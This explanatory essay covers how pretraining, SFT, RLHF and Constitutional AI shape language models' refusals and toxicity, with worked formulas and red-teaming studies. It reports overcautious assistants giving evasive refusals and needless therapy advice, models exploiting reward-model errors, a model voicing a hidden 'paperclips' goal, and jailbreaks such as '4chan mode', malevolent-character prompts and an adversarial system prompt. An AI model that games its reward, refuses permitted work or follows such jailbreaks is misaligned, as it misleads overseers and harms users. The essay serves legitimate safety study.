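Base models refuse some harmful requests even without instructions or examples. Three base models from different developers, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests when the prompt was only formatted as a dialogue with an assistant. Their chat versions refused 90%.

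The count relied on stock openings such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", so it missed refusals worded differently. Small changes to a prompt can also change a base model's refusal rate substantially. In the URIAL experiments, where plain Llama 2 models scored about 1.5 for safety, the labels before the text were "Query" and "Answer", which did not suggest an assistant with standards to uphold.

Many of these refusals may come from other chatbots. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when its refusals had begun to spread across the web. Qwen's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in Qwen 2's pretraining data, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Part of the base alignment of a model with this history may come from RLHF applied to other models,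 whose outputs became part of its training text.

LLaMA 1 is the best check on this, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, often some version of "I don't understand" or "I don't know how", while Vicuna, a chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. The internal direction that governs refusal also transferred less well between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna than between the base and chat versions of Qwen and Gemma. Sentences like "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" are common on help forums, so a model may learn to write them while learning very little about harm.

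Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused only 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only speaker labels. When the prompt began with an introduction that described an assistant giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" but didn't mention harm, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were again claims of ignorance.

### One model, many characters

A description of a polite assistant can produce refusals because a base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of speaker. The early GPT-4 wrote as a forum member when it completed an answer on a gun-rights forum, and a model given the HHH prompt writes as a considerate assistant. A base model's alignment prior for a character is the range of good and bad behaviour it draws on when told to play that character.

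Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out Anthropic's fullest statement of this view, for which they claim no originality. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate a great variety of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest version, each training example works as evidence about who is speaking. If *h* is a possible character, *x* a request and *y* the answer, training on that answer shifts the weight of each character roughly as Bayes' rule would:

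*P*(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*h* | *x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*)

Suppose a base model gives equal weight to a considerate professional, who answers politely 90% of the time, and a rude forum regular, who does so 30% of the time. After one polite answer, the professional's weight is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. After three, it is 96%. The professional is also more likely to refuse to help build a bomb, so the polite answers make a refusal more likely even if none of them has anything to do with bombs. The same arithmetic applies whether the polite answers are in a prompt or in the training data, which would explain why the HHH prompt and a small amount of SFT can have similar effects.

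The view also explains some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code that the user didn't request go on to express a wish to harm people. The same training doesn't have this effect if the user asks for insecure code, because adding a flaw is evidence of a malicious character only when nobody asked for it. Researchers also began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of a runaway AI. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this, and suggest that the model drew on writing about AI from its pretraining.

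Marks and colleagues also describe evidence against the strict version. One example is the coin-flip test that Nguyen used on open models, here with a plan to poison a city's water as the harmful task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an 88% probability to the result that selects the harmless task and 1% to the other, while its base model usually stayed near 50%. The result was part of the user's turn, so a model that had only settled on a character for the Assistant should have had no reason to favour either side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when the researchers gave it the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue around it. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they also leave open the possibility that post-training gives the model preferences of its own.

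A more general objection is that the view is hard to prove wrong. Some near-gibberish strings can make a chat model comply with a harmful request, though no plausible character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues reply that such strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk might change how a character behaves. That may be right, but if humanlike behavior supports the view and bizarre behavior counts as a faulty portrayal, few observations could count against it. Marks and colleagues concede that they don't know how complete the view is, and they expect that much heavier post-training could make it less accurate.

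The difficulty for the persona view that bears most directly on harmlessness concerns models' internal features, the patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts. Most of a chat model's features are already in its base model. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% were specific to the chat version. But the new features often concern refusal, so the persona view could be right about where an assistant's manners and knowledge come from and still leave out part of what makes it refuse.

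## How RLHF shifts a base model's answers

Unlike a prompt, RLHF changes the model's parameters, so its effect carries over from one conversation to the next. In an idealised form of RLHF, a short formula gives the probability of every answer when training is complete, with one factor for the starting model and another for the raters' judgements.

### Demonstrations

OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT begins with SFT on the contractors' example answers. Li and colleagues write the loss as

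*L*(φ) = −E[ log *π*_φ(*y* | *x*) ]

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the contractor's answer, and *π*_φ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model with parameters φ gives to that answer. E is the average over the demonstrations. This is essentially the pretraining loss, applied to answers that contractors wrote for this training.

SFT never shows the model a bad answer labelled as bad. It makes harmful answers less likely only by making the demonstrated kind of answer more likely, since the probabilities must add up to 1. The effect on harmlessness therefore depends a good deal on whether the demonstrations include harmful requests and how the contractors answered them.

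### Turning comparisons into a reward

To collect comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues asked each contractor to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, most of them generated by SFT models. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The reward model's score for an answer is a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). To fit these scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into scores. It assumes that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

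*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)]))

The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability this formula assigns to the rater's choice, so it is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one.

Under this formula, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the gaps matter, because adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer that answer to the alternatives, but it can still be unsafe if the alternatives are bad too.

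### Who the raters are and what they count as harmful

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It tested applicants on recognising sensitive text, ranking answers as its researchers did, and writing careful answers to sensitive prompts. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

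Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions for the final evaluation. Under those instructions, a harmless answer treats people with kindness and respect, contains no abusive or threatening language, gives no bad real-world advice, and doesn't promote illegal activity. It also avoids sexual or violent content unless the user asked for it. In borderline cases, raters should choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

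Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in their training comparisons. They let the model give harmful answers to users who asked for them and left refusal training for later work. A reward model trained on such comparisons may well score a competent answer to a harmful request above a refusal.

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. The crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly in the United States, used their own intuitions about what counts as harmful. In the harmlessness task, which was separate from the helpfulness task, they tried to provoke the model, saw two answers at each turn, and picked the more harmful one to continue the conversation. The reward model then learned to score the other answer higher. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons in a sample,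 where guessing would give 50%. The sample mixed both tasks, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement about harm alone.

### The objective and its optimum

In the reinforcement-learning step, the objective is to maximise

*J*(*π*) = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − *β* *D*ₖₗ( *π* ‖ *π*₀ )

Here *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the model it started as, and the average is over answers that *π* generates. The KL penalty grows as *π*'s probabilities move away from those of *π*₀. A larger *β* gives this penalty more weight, which keeps *π* closer to *π*₀.

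The penalty is essential to the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained on reward alone would do best by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. The base model's probabilities would then have no influence on the final model. This would be a bad outcome even with a perfect reward, because a language model should be able to phrase things in more than one way.

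With the penalty, the best possible model for a given prompt is

*π*\*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / *β* ) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write out the KL penalty, so that the objective for one prompt becomes the average of *r* − *β* log(*π* / *π*₀). Rearranging the formula for *π*\* gives *r* = *β* log(*π*\* / *π*₀) + *β* log *Z*. After substituting this for *r*, the *π*₀ terms cancel and leave

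*J*(*π*) = *β* log *Z*(*x*) − *β* *D*ₖₗ( *π* ‖ *π*\* )

Training can't change *β* log *Z*, and the KL divergence is never negative, so *J* is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when *π* equals *π*\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as an inference problem.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(*r*/*β*) as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. If *β* is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the ideal trained model produces each text with the probability that the starting model would, given that the text is inoffensive. Sampling from the starting model and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive would give the same result without any training.

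Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes *Z* and shows what each stage supplies. For any two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt,

log [ *π*\*(*a*) / *π*\*(*b*) ] = log [ *π*₀(*a*) / *π*₀(*b*) ] + [ *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) ] / *β*

The left side is the log-odds of *a* against *b* after training. It equals the log-odds before training plus the reward gap divided by *β*. When *β* is 1, RLHF multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by the reward model's estimate of the odds that a rater prefers *a*.

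DPO uses the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives *β* log(*π*\* / *π*₀) plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for *r* in the Bradley–Terry loss and fit the assistant directly to the raters' choices.

### The same rewards on two starting models

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the model can respond with a harmful answer, a refusal, or safe help, such as explaining the danger and suggesting a lawful alternative. Their rewards are −2, 1 and 2, and *β* is 1. The table shows the formula's results for two starting models.

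| Answer | Reward | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −2 | 70% | 7% | 95% | 41% |
| Refusal | 1 | 20% | 39% | 4% | 35% |
| Safe help | 2 | 10% | 54% | 1% | 24% |

The figures for model A come from multiplying 0.70 by exp(−2), 0.20 by exp(1) and 0.10 by exp(2). The products are 0.095, 0.544 and 0.739, and dividing each by the sum of all three gives the shares after training.

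Both models had identical RLHF, but model B still gives the harmful answer about six times as often. The reward gap between refusal and harm is 3, so training divides the odds of harm against refusal by about 20 in both models. In model A, those odds start at 3.5 to 1 and end at roughly 1 to 6. In model B, they start at almost 24 to 1, so harm remains slightly more likely than refusal after training. Weakening the penalty to *β* = 0.5 would reduce the difference, with the harmful share falling to 0.2% for model A and 2% for model B.

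The harmful share never reaches zero, because exp(*r*/*β*) is positive for any finite reward. Korbak and colleagues contrast this kind of reward with an absolute rule, such as a ban on curse words, which sets the probability of every forbidden text to zero and leaves all other texts in their original proportions.

### Counting SFT's share

In most RLHF, *π*₀ is an SFT model, so the starting log-odds already include the effect of SFT. Suppose the log-odds of harm against refusal are 3.2 for the base model, 1.3 after SFT and −1.7 after RLHF. SFT then accounts for 1.9 of the total shift of 4.9, or 39%.

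Measured in percentage points instead, SFT lowers the harmful share by 25 points and RLHF by 63, so SFT appears to account for only 28% of the total drop. RLHF applied directly to the base model would have lowered the share by 54 points, because equally strong reinforcement learning has a different effect in percentage points depending on where it starts. The drop measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to how much the same RLHF would reduce harmful answers in another.

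The starting model can also differ from the published SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT baseline on the demonstrations for 16 passes, but began RLHF from a separate version trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The difference between their SFT baseline and InstructGPT is therefore not exactly the effect of reinforcement learning. The standard InstructGPT objective also rewarded accurate prediction of pretraining text, to keep the model from losing ability on other tasks. The optimum of this objective is therefore not quite *π*\*, and pretraining data influenced the model during reinforcement learning as well as before.

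In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic did not fine-tune the model on demonstrations before RLHF. It started RLHF from a context-distilled model, which behaves similarly to the base model with the HHH prompt. The starting policy, *π*₀, was therefore much closer to the pretrained model than InstructGPT's was.

### Where training departs from the formula

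Developers use a far weaker penalty than the worked example does. Ouyang and colleagues set *β* to 0.02. At that value, a reward gap of 3 would multiply the odds by exp(150), or about 10⁶⁵, which would outweigh any plausible difference between starting models. A model that reached this optimum would give nearly the same top-scoring answer every time.

Real training stops well before that. Anthropic set the corresponding number to 0.001, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as perhaps completely unnecessary. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The starting model still matters,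 largely because training ends early. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change well but not its exact size.

Anthropic's team also found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They compared this with drawing several answers from the starting model and keeping the best, and conjectured that RLHF in this range might only be concentrating the model on things it could already do. They called the underlying question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain the square-root pattern.

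Training also departs from the formula when good answers are rare. The formula raises the probability of every high-reward answer, including those the starting model would almost never give, but in practice the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model writes during training. InstructGPT's training covered 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. If a model gives safe help 1% of the time, eight attempts at one prompt have about an 8% chance of producing any. Over thousands of similar prompts, the model will produce some such answers and can learn from them, but an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably never appear. The quality of the base model or SFT can therefore determine whether the model ever writes the best kind of answer for RLHF to reinforce.

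The reward model also makes mistakes. OpenAI's reward model predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors it was trained on, and about 70% of other contractors' choices. Some errors come from the raters' biases, such as preferring answers that agree with them. Others appear because the language model is trained to produce whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates.

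Anthropic tested whether assistants learn to exploit errors in the reward model by splitting its comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. It trained assistants on the scores from one and checked them with the other. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, which suggests that the assistants had begun to exploit the first model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust. Both reward models learned from the same pool of raters, so the test would miss any error they shared.

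The formula applies separately to each training prompt. Answers to other prompts change through generalisation, since the same parameters produce all the answers. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages even though more than 96% of its training data was in English, but it often replied in English. Refusals might also carry over only partly to unfamiliar requests.

For simplicity, the comparison between models A and B also gives both the same reward model. In practice, raters usually compare answers from the model being developed or from related models. Nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons used answers from 52-billion-parameter models, and its smaller models were harder to train, probably because their answers were unlike those the reward model had learned to score. Two developers who follow the same recipe may therefore have different reward models as well as different base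 models.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A reward is a single number, so somebody has to decide how to weigh help against harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of two answers to a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One is more helpful because it is more complete and better organised, but the other is less harmful. A rater who has to choose the better answer overall must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different raters will weigh them differently.

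Changing what raters judge can reverse the effect of RLHF. If raters in the earlier example had judged only how well each answer met the request, the rewards might have been 2 for the harmful answer, 1 for safe help and −2 for the refusal. Model A's harmful share would then rise from 70% to about 95%. This is consistent with how easily crowdworkers provoked harmful answers from Anthropic's helpfulness-only models.

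In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic also measured this conflict in its reward models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially for large models. When Anthropic made harmlessness count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but only 1.5% for the largest. Larger models are presumably better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, so they can apply a different standard to each.

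The assistants could still become too cautious. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model can score well on hostile prompts just by recognising and declining them, which is easier to learn than giving good advice.

The way Anthropic collected comparisons made this worse. Because crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful answer, conversations deteriorated, and the later turns contained few examples of a very good response. The reward model learned that refusing is better than helping with a robbery, but its training data contained little evidence that talking the robber out of it is better still. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts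 during reinforcement learning, and recommended that others ask crowdworkers to choose the better answer instead.

*Safe RLHF* has raters rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer's safety using 14 categories of harm. The developers then choose how to balance the two goals during reinforcement learning. The goals still conflict, but the separate rankings make the conflict visible in the data.

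### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaces human labels for harm with comparisons made by a language model, guided by a short list of written principles. People still compare answers for helpfulness. One aim was to get fewer evasive answers than human harm labels had produced.

The method starts with an assistant that has had RLHF only for helpfulness and so complies with many harmful requests. Given such a request, the assistant writes an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it. Developers then use the rewritten answers for SFT. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers train the reward model on these choices together with the human helpfulness comparisons, then run reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

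The rewriting changes *π*₀ by making harmless answers more common before reinforcement learning begins, which gives the algorithm more of them to reinforce. The automated comparisons change *r*. The formula still applies, but it no longer separates the contribution of pretraining as clearly. People supply the principles, but a short list can't cover what makes a particular answer dangerous or cruel. The judging model must have learned most of that in pretraining, so some of the harmlessness that the reward adds also comes from pretraining.

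## Measured effects of RLHF on toxic and harmful answers

The formula for ideal RLHF predicts which way a model's answers will move, but how far they move in practice has to be measured. Published measurements use different "before" models. Some use the base model alone, while others use a base model with a prompt or an older assistant that had already been post-trained.

### InstructGPT and the request to be respectful

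Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the base model it was trained from. They took 5,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, with about as many mild openings as toxic ones. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, always picking its most likely next token, and Perspective API scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers ran the test without an instruction, then with a request to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and then with a request for "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

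| Model | No instruction | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT (RLHF with pretraining text mixed in) | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text. OpenAI reports that it then produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. This figure presumably counts outputs above some threshold, since the average toxicity score was only 16% lower. Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, it was much more toxic.

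Contractors also rated continuations of 1,729 of the prompts, with and without the respectful instruction, and their ratings agreed with the classifier's. They rated the SFT model's continuations the least toxic, but also the worst fit for the prompts and the ones they liked least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model often wrote very short or broken text.

The table also helps separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. In the respectful condition, SFT alone lowered the score to 0.199, nearly all of the drop from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. In the offensive condition, the SFT model scored slightly below GPT-3, and the large increase came only with reinforcement learning. The gap between the offensive and respectful scores was about 0.05 for GPT-3, 0.06 for the SFT model and 0.20 for InstructGPT. So reinforcement learning mainly made the model follow instructions about toxicity,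 including instructions to be offensive. This is to be expected, because the contractors put helpfulness first in the training comparisons.

InstructGPT also follows harmful instructions. In an example that OpenAI picked to illustrate the problem, the prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions of the same sort, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT answered with a paragraph of shoplifting tips. RLHF made this answer more useful to a thief. Ouyang and colleagues say that following harmful instructions is perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

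InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Each test gives the model two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and one with "she", and measures how evenly it divides probability between them. An even split scores 1. GPT-3 scored 0.735 on Winogender, which tests pronouns, and 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs, while InstructGPT scored 0.737 and 0.413. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its scores to 0.696 and 0.243, which counts as more bias. However, Ouyang and colleagues note that the model may only have favored one sentence in each pair more strongly, whether or not that sentence was stereotyped.

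Contractors judged InstructGPT's answers to customers' own prompts more suitable for a customer assistant than GPT-3's. Sexual, violent and denigrating content was too rare in those answers to show a significant difference between the models. A developer who looked only at ordinary use could therefore easily miss an effect of RLHF on harm, good or bad.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

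Anthropic trained on harmlessness directly, so its results are a better guide to what RLHF can do when raters reward harmlessness. However, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the trained assistants with the context-distilled model their RLHF started from, not the plain base model, so the comparison leaves out whatever the HHH prompt had already contributed.

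Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose between their answers at each turn. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. By this measure too, assistants trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were much less harmful than those trained only for helpfulness, a difference that *Constitutional AI* later described as significant.

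The gap between those two kinds of assistant is more informative than the gap with the baseline, because both assistants went through reinforcement learning and differed mainly in what the raters had rewarded. The main dataset had fewer harmlessness comparisons than helpfulness ones (about 44,000 versus 96,000), and a later round added 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons.

Elo scores only rank models against each other, so an assistant could win most of its comparisons and still often give harmful answers if the other model gave them even more often.

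### Attacks on plain, prompted and trained models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* provides the most useful early evidence, because Anthropic tested several versions of the same base models under attack. The company recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an assistant behave badly in conversation, a practice called red teaming. A typical attack lasted up to four turns, and at each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two answers, as in Anthropic's other harmlessness data. The researchers assigned models at random and didn't tell the workers which one they were attacking. The workers made 38,961 attacks in total.

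The base models had 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and at each size the team tested four versions:

- The plain model was the base model with one example conversation in front of it, to establish the format. This is about as close to a true base model as a chat can get.
- The prompted model had the effect of the full HHH prompt, with its 14 conversations.
- The rejection-sampling version had the prompted model write 16 answers. A reward model then ranked them, and the worker saw the two least harmful.
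- The RLHF version began as the prompted model and went through reinforcement learning against the same reward model, without SFT on human-written demonstrations.

Comparing the plain and prompted models measures the effect of the prompt. Comparing the prompted model with rejection sampling measures the effect of using human judgements only to select among the model's answers. RLHF uses the same judgements to change the model itself.

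Ganguli and colleagues measured each attack's success in two ways. The attacker rated it from 0 to 4 after the conversation. The researchers also used a reward model to score every answer for harmlessness and kept the lowest score in each conversation.

The HHH prompt offered hardly any protection. Attackers' ratings did not discernibly differ between the plain and prompted models, and the reward model scored the largest plain model as less harmful than the largest prompted one. This was surprising because the same prompt had reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers suggest that RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed list of half-sentences, may be an easier test than a person who adapts to the model's replies.

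Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, according to the attackers' ratings. They also scored well on the reward model, where RLHF models matched them only at 52 billion parameters.

Rejection sampling only selects among answers the model has already produced, so its success is evidence of what pretraining contributes. The prompted model hadn't been trained on human judgements of harm, yet its 16 attempts must often have included a couple of fairly harmless ones, which human feedback made it possible to find. The selection is also a modest statistical change. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the KL divergence for keeping the best *k* of *N* samples as log(*N*/*k*), which is about 2.1 for 2 out of 16. However, the selected answers tended to be harmless because they were evasive, so the base model was often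 supplying a way to dodge the request rather than a good response to it.

The evidence is limited for the paper's best-known claim, that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger while the other versions don't. The reward model's scores showed this trend clearly, but RLHF had trained the models to get high scores from that kind of reward model, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect good scores by design. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

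Another problem with attributing the trend to model size is that each assistant was trained with a reward model of its own size. All the reward models had learned from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, so small assistants could have done worse because their training signal was worse. Rejection sampling used the same size-matched reward models and showed no such trend, which suggests that poor reward models aren't the whole explanation, but this evidence isn't conclusive.

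The attackers' ratings have weaknesses too. Attackers reported success about 35% of the time across all the models, but more than half of the attacks were on prompted models, so this figure isn't the failure rate of RLHF. Three reviewers reread 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model. Their agreement with the attackers was low, at a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. About 50 people carried out some 80% of the attacks, but the main results remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the attackers' skill and in how harmful their aims were.

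RLHF reduced the average harm but did not eliminate the worst cases. In one published conversation, the RLHF model complied with a harmful request for several turns, inventing some of the information, before it refused. Attempts to get help with mildly unethical acts, such as lying or cheating, succeeded more often than attempts to get hate speech or violent content. The researchers suspect this is because the harm in mildly unethical requests is subtler.

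Anthropic's staff also found a weakness that doesn't appear in the published attacks. When they asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character or enter "4chan mode", it produced offensive text. Crowdworkers' attacks had supplied the training data for harmlessness, and the same crowd then tested the model, so a low success rate for that crowd is weaker evidence about people who use other methods. It is also little evidence about specialised dangers, because the researchers saw no attempts to get malicious code and doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

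### GPT-4 and Llama 2

Outsiders often have no base model to compare later commercial models with. OpenAI largely measured GPT-4's published safety gains against GPT-3.5, an earlier assistant that had also been post-trained. The two models also differ in pretraining, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between them comes from pretraining and how much from RLHF.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) included GPT-3, an older base model, alongside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the standard RealToxicityPrompts measure, the newer models had around a 1% chance of producing toxic text after non-toxic openings, compared with the 50% that Gehman and colleagues had found for GPT-3. The fall is so large that post-training very probably accounts for much of it. But the newer models also had different pretraining and received a system prompt and a task description, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

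*DecodingTrust* also tried an adversarial system prompt, which included the line "You do not need to align with human morals," and found that it could bring toxic output back. By then OpenAI had trained its models to refuse some instructions, which it hadn't done for the original InstructGPT, but the operator's instructions still strongly influenced toxicity.

Llama 2 allows a better comparison because Meta released both pretrained and chat versions. Meta tested them on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and toxic output almost disappeared in the chat versions. This test includes the true base model, but the chat versions had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so it measures only their combined effect. The gap also depends on testing the base model without a helpful prompt. With the URIAL prompt, the largest Llama 2 base model came close to its chat version's safety score on plainly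 worded harmful requests. On a test that easy, most of the gap between base and chat models reflects how the base model responds by default.

### Separating SFT from preference training

InstructGPT's results suggest that SFT can account for most of a drop in toxicity. Similarly, Olmo 3's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests was lowest right after SFT.

But SFT doesn't have this effect automatically. In *PKU-SAFERLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama base models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers. The models then answered tens of thousands of prompts, many written to draw out 19 kinds of harm. People and an AI system together labelled the roughly 265,000 answers. About half were unsafe, and 72.5% of those were moderately severe, which usually means the behaviour would break the law.

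That share is not comparable with Olmo 3's rate, because the prompts and base models were different and the researchers deliberately kept varied answers, many of them sampled with extra randomness. Even so, a model can clearly be a fluent assistant after SFT and still help with many harmful requests. Olmo 3's low rate after SFT is presumably due to safety examples in its training data. If a developer's demonstrations contain few harmful requests, much more harmful behavior remains for preference training to remove.

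The choice of preference algorithm also affects a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) tracked the values models expressed during post-training. To separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the data, they trained models with different preference algorithms on a synthetic preference dataset whose values they controlled. The models ended up with different values even when the preference data was the same.

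RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in the idealised theory, but real training runs with the two methods can produce different models from the same comparisons. A change in a safety score after a DPO stage, such as Olmo 3's, may therefore not be due to the preference data alone. *Value Drifts* measures expressed values rather than refusals of harmful requests, so it doesn't show how large such an effect on harmlessness would be.

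### When later training makes a model less safe

A model that is safe after one training stage may become less safe in the next. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful requests. A separate AI model judged each response nine times, and the study used the majority verdict. Nearly all the comparisons are between finished assistants, so the study is evidence about later changes to safety, not about how much safety post-training adds to a base model overall.

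Some developers have trained two assistants from the same base model, one for ordinary instructions and one for long reasoning. In comparisons of these pairs, the reasoning versions were generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Ministral 3 was an exception, as its two versions behaved differently from those in every other family. Reasoning helped against a stronger kind of attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response, so the ranking of two models can depend on the attack. Qwen3-Next's reasoning version was among the three safest models overall when each model was ranked by its worst results.

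Part of the apparent danger of reasoning comes from how responses are scored. Li, Zhen and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the final answer or the reasoning before it was harmful. They tested four models whose long reasoning could be switched on or off. On SORRY-Bench, without added attacks on the reasoning, the average unsafe rate was 16.3% with reasoning on and 9.3% with it off. When only final answers were counted, the rate with reasoning on was 10.8%, so most of the increase came from harmful material in the reasoning, some of it before a refusal. Whether that matters depends on whether users can read the reasoning.

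The most striking fall in safety followed distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's output. DeepSeek used SFT to train several smaller models on reasoning written by its R1 model, with no apparent aim of making them harmful. On requests from the AdvBench benchmark with an added passage that imitates the start of compliant reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's unsafe rate rose from 7.9% before this training to 58.6% after it.

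Li, Zhen and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that distillation of this kind generally causes a "systematic degradation" of safety. Under the same type of attack, distillation made two of the five models they discuss more resistant (Qwen3-8B and the base version of Qwen2.5-32B) and made little difference to two others. Some of the models were also base models when distillation began, so they had no safety post-training to lose. The Llama result is still serious. A model that scores well on safety at one stage may not stay safe once a developer trains it for something else, and the researchers argue that safety should be an explicit objective at every stage.

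In one study, commercial assistants from late 2025 rarely gave unsafe responses to plain harmful requests. GPT-5.2 did so for 0.19% of AdvBench requests, Gemini 3 Pro for 1.54% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 1.92%. These rates reflect whatever pretraining, filters and later training each company used, so they can't be credited to RLHF alone.

The format of a request can make more difference to safety than which company built the model. DeepSeek V3.2 responded unsafely to 1.73% of the AdvBench requests through a chat interface, but to 40.58% through an interface for filling in missing text, even without an attack. The second interface is much more like the text completion of pretraining, so a chat test may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves as a text completer.

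### What refusal and toxicity scores miss

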